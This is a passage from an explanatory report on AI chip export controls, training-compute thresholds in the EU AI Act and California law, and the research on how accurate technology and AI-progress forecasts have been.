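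The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made bandwidth a formal criterion. The revision covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. For exports of these chips from the United States to China, it changed the policy from "a presumption of denial to a case-by-case review". The exports still need a licence, which officials can refuse. The Bureau gave no reason for the bandwidth limit, but the H20 suggests a likely one.

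The new limits are also slightly above the specifications of an existing chip. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 20,900, and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. In 2000, officials left a similar margin above the 26,000-MTOPS computers they expected.

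An independent American laboratory must also check the chips' specifications, and sales to China must not delay orders from American customers. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau can be at most half the total shipped to customers in the United States. For example, if American customers have received 100,000 H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to 50,000.

DRAM is the separate memory in which most AI chips keep a model's parameters. The rule counts all the bandwidth between the processor and this memory, whether or not the two share a package. It doesn't count memory built into the processor, so a chip without DRAM has a bandwidth of zero under the rule and always passes the bandwidth test. Groq's latest chip, which keeps parameters in on-chip memory, can read them at 150 terabytes per second, 23 times the limit. Such a chip still has to meet the TPP limit, but the bandwidth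 test doesn't measure how fast it can run a model. A limit on bandwidth to wherever the parameters are stored would close this gap.

### How far the controls hold China back

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export. Under the 2025 controls, the gap was 23.6×, the ratio of the B300's TPP to the H20's. After the government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, the gap fell to 3.54×. The gap had been the same under the 2022 rule, which allowed exports of the H800, a chip with the same TPP as the H200.

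The estimate covers only Nvidia's chips and does not use the limits of January 2026. A chip just below a TPP of 21,000 would reduce the gap to about 2.7×. Any such figure also depends on what one measures:

| Advantage of the B300 | Over the H20 | Over the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6× | 3.54× |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16× | 2.57× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0× | 1.7× |

So for work limited by memory, the H20 was already within a factor of two of the B300, and allowing the H200 changed little. Even the 3.54× figure depends on using 4-bit numbers, the format in which the B300 gets its highest TPP. With 16-bit numbers, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

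These comparisons are for single chips and don't measure how many a country can obtain. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad or buy them from domestic makers. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that the H200 is only slightly more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but Huawei's production capacity was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025. Access to the H200 may therefore matter more for how much computing power China can obtain than for how fast each chip is.

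If the limits stay fixed, the gap will grow as American chips improve. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of at least 64,000, about four times that of the H200. The government will then have to choose, as it did in the MTOPS years, between raising the limits and letting them become stricter each year.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some newer laws count the operations used to train an AI model instead of the speed of a machine.

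| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a capable model below the threshold. California's threshold is part of the legal definition of a "frontier model", so it leaves less room for judgement. Developers of such models must report serious safety incidents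 and publish information about each new model, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The $100 million training run in the first section's example would just reach the EU threshold, while reaching California's would take a run ten times as large. Unlike TPP, these laws count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can do twice as many operations in the same time on the same chips, and so reach the threshold sooner without necessarily getting a better model.

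### Sara Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and longer reasoning can make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023). Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters, and although its developer trained it on more text, it used only about a fifth as much training compute.

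Hooker recommended that thresholds change as the field does, for example by covering a fixed percentage of new models, and that regulators combine compute with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. They saw it as an inexpensive way to identify the few models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this purpose because it tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test scores may be better evidence of danger, but they are available later and cost more to obtain.

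Outsiders can also check compute to some extent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could account for its chips' working hours to show that too few remain for a secret training run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 83 million H100-hours, so a centre with 5,000 H100s would need almost two years. A run of 10^25 operations would take the same centre only ten weeks, which is much easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a run over several small centres, and that better algorithms will make verification harder.

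A first filter can flag some harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but it fails if it misses the most capable ones. In 2024 the leading models also had the most training compute, so Heim and Koessler's argument was strong. The argument is weaker for California's threshold now that Anthropic has trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's count includes everything that the law counts, those models are not "frontier models" under California law.

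The EU's threshold is less open to Hooker's criticism. It is ten times lower than California's, so it can catch models that California's misses, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. The criticism therefore applies much more to a threshold that alone decides which models are covered than to one that starts an inquiry.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, but if training efficiency improves 3 to 10× a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in one to two years. To keep catching models with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold would have to fall at that rate, whereas to keep covering only the few largest training runs, it would have to rise with budgets, as the MTOPS limits rose with hardware. Legislators therefore have to decide which of the two they want.

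Both laws include a way to update their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year from 2027. At the faster rate of progress, even annual updates could leave a threshold well out of date.

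## How well technology trends have predicted the future

Officials who set export limits had to forecast hardware a year or two ahead, and their forecast for 2002 was wrong. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about trends in general, so researchers have run hindcasts on dozens of technologies at once, forecasting past years using only the data available beforehand.

### Progress with time or with production

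In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar power to beer. They used the data to test six rules that earlier researchers had proposed.

| Rule | What determines the cost of a unit |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | The total number of units ever made |
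| Wright, lagged | The total made up to a year earlier |
| Goddard | The number made that year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | The total ever made and the number made that year |
| Nordhaus | The date and the total ever made |

In its general form, Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by doing.

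Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The choice of rule mattered little overall, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Some of the best forecasts were for products that changed slowly, such as beer, sodium and cane sugar.

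Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the expected error grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 5.

Moore's and Wright's laws predict costs about equally well because production usually grows exponentially while costs fall exponentially. Suppose solar panel production doubles every three years and the cost of panels falls 10% a year. Cost then falls 27% with each doubling, so both laws fit. Their predictions diverge only if production growth changes. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict that cost falls 19% a year, while Moore's would still predict 10%.

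Forecasters of AI algorithms have the same problem, because training compute and research effort both grew while methods improved.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock.

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shock is that year's random departure from it. After a bad year, the cost doesn't return to an old trend line, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. On average, this was more accurate than extending a fitted line.

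A forecaster estimates μ from the last m years and projects it τ years ahead. Each future year brings a new shock, which adds τ to the variance of the error, measured in units of the variance of one shock. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of 1/m. The projection multiplies that mistake by τ, which adds τ²/m to the variance. Together,

variance of the error = τ + τ²/m.

For a forecast ten years ahead from ten years of data, the variance is 10 + 100/10, or 20, so the typical error is √20, about 4.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock. With five years of data, it is √30, about 5.5 times. Even if μ were known exactly, the typical error would still be √10, about 3.2 times.

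Farmer and Lafond's full formula also multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because a forecaster must estimate the size of the shocks from the same few years. This raises the typical errors to 5.1 and 7.7 shocks. In more than 6,000 hindcasts of real technologies, each based on five yearly changes in cost, squared errors were about twice what the formula predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would.

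The table applies that doubling to ten-year forecasts made from ten years of data, which gives a typical error of √40, or about 6.3 shocks. It omits the extra factor because the size of the shocks comes from each technology's full record. The last column shows how long each technology would normally take to improve by the amount of the error.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Expected gain in ten years | Typical error | Error in years |
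|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 150× | 4.6× | 3 |
| DRAM memory | 36% | 90× | 11× | 5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 4,400× | 190× | 6 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 2.7× | 2.6× | 9 |

For solar panels, the typical forecast error is almost as large as the expected gain, so a decade with hardly any progress would not be surprising. Forecasts for transistors are typically off by a larger factor, but they would miss the date when transistors reach a given level by only about three years.

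Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across Farmer and Lafond's sample, the size of a shock was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both on a logarithmic scale. Dividing a forecast's typical error by the rate of improvement converts it to an error in years. For any technology that improves quickly, a ten-year forecast is typically off by about five years.

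Forecast errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond increased the data used for each forecast from 4 years to 16, roughly as they would if the underlying rates of improvement had stayed constant. There was some evidence that technologies improved more slowly than forecast over horizons longer than 11 years.

These results may be too favourable, because they cover only technologies that turned out to improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the start could not have seen. The exclusion makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster also has to judge whether a new technology will improve. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by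 a factor of about three.

### Units that survive a change of design

Cost per unit is a poor measure of progress if the unit changes. A television set of 2010 did far more than one of 1960, so the price of a set understates progress. *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, a 2008 talk by Christopher Magee of MIT, addresses this with a functional performance metric, which measures how well a technology does its job as a ratio of output to input, such as bits per second per dollar. The metric doesn't depend on how the technology works, so a forecaster can follow it from one design to the next.

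Magee and Heebyung Koh built such series for information technology, most of which go back to the nineteenth century.

| Job | Measures | Successive designs |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | Amount per unit of volume and per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Moving information | Bits per second, in total and relative to cost | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
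| Computing | Instructions per second, in total and per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008) counted only devices that beat everything before them. By this measure, information technology improved 19 to 37% a year and energy technology only 3 to 13%. Performance did not jump in either field when one design replaced another. Later work extended the approach to 73 measures in 28 fields, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Rates of improvement ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018).

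Magee thinks this continuity helps to explain why Gordon Moore's forecast worked. Moore was unknowingly extending a trend in computing that had already lasted about fifty years. He also worked in a field where a tenfold gain took three and a half years, whereas a battery engineer might have needed a whole career to see as much progress. Moore could easily have chosen a logistic curve, which levels off. Such a curve fits his original data with a ceiling below 10^4, but by 2008 the measure had reached about 10^9.

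A functional trend can also continue while its causes change. Magee's *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development* (2009) estimated that about two thirds of the progress in computation over forty years came from better materials and manufacturing processes. In Nvidia's breakdown of its thousandfold gain from 2012 to the H100, better transistors accounted for only 13% on a logarithmic scale. The methods differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the sources of progress had shifted.

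However, measuring progress in a constant unit doesn't guarantee a constant growth rate. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed Koh and Magee's six series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They rejected a constant growth rate in all six and found that doubling times had become shorter. A century of data was not enough to choose between several accelerating curves, which fitted the past almost equally well but diverged widely when extended. One kind reached infinity at a finite date, so it must eventually fail.

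### A successful forecast in chess

Extrapolating trends has had one well-known success in AI. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It showed a program surpassing Kasparov in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him.

Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data for their chess forecast, and their target was on the same scale as the data because chess ratings apply to both people and programs. Like the newer capability indexes, chess ratings combine gains from hardware and software, so the forecast didn't need separate estimates of the two.

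Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call the chess forecast an exception. They suggest that most earlier attempts failed because they aimed at something vague, such as machine intelligence, for which no such scale existed. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra had to use estimates of the brain's computing power instead. The chess forecast is only one success, and getting the date exactly right was partly luck, because Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that a forecast based on even a good series can easily be off by a year or more.

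### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of recent AI progress with what different groups had expected. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

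| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
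| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but his forecasts for the two test scores were still far off. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 appeared to be on track, but his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high.

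The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, but the scores were following a curve on which going from 2% to 4% was as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

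Some forecasts were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

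Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated this period, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next. The forecasts covered the same few companies over the same months, so one unexpected change, such as the success of reasoning models, could have made many of them wrong at once. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, the errors share shocks, so they shouldn't count as independent tests.

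### Applying the tests to algorithms and special chips

Few of the series for AI algorithms or specialised chips are as long as those in the hindcasts. The main regression on training efficiency covers 2012 to 2023, the study of prices for a fixed test score covers 19 months, and Anton has had only three generations. Farmer and Lafond's full formula requires more than three yearly changes, so it can't estimate the error for prices or for Anton. Measuring at shorter intervals would add data points but wouldn't show how often the trend changes over several years. New benchmarks won't necessarily provide longer records either, since leading ones often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

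The training-efficiency series is just long enough for a rough calculation. At 3× a year, efficiency would improve 243-fold in five years. If progress in algorithms is as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed of improvement and size of shocks implies, that forecast, made from ten years of data, would typically be wrong by a factor of about 27, equivalent to missing the date by three years. This calculation applies their relation to a technology improving faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest in their sample, so the factor of 27 is only an indication of how wide the range could be.

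Progress in classical algorithms and single-purpose chips can be measured in more stable units than progress in language models. Sorting a list is the same task it was in 1960, Bitcoin miners always want more hashes per second, and chemists can compare generations of the Anton supercomputer by simulated microseconds per day. These functional metrics stay useful through hardware changes that would make a count of FLOP/s useless. For language models, the loss on a fixed text keeps its meaning, but it misses much of what users now want from a model, and developers can tune models to do well on a popular test.

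The shocks are a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme shocks in their cost data, but a family of classical algorithms typically improves only once or twice after the first method, sometimes enormously. Bitcoin mining also made one huge jump with the first dedicated chips and then gained little from better design, so an average rate would describe neither period. The cost data may show fewer extreme shocks partly because an industry's average cost changes gradually as factories adopt a new design, while a better algorithm can replace the old one at once.

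AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. AI Impacts was looking for such events, so the list shows that large jumps happen but not how often to expect them.

Selection bias affects the specialised-chip series most. Anton, the TPU and Bitcoin miners are well documented because they worked, while a company that cancels a disappointing chip has little reason to publish its performance. A growth rate based only on successful chips is therefore too optimistic a forecast for a new one. The survey of 113 algorithm families is less affected, because it included families that improved little or not at all, which made up nearly half of the total.

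Forecasts have the same selection problem, because people remember the chess prediction and forget many that failed. Forecasters can avoid it by recording predictions in advance and scoring all of them, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for their scenario's measurable predictions. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell how reliable its methods are.
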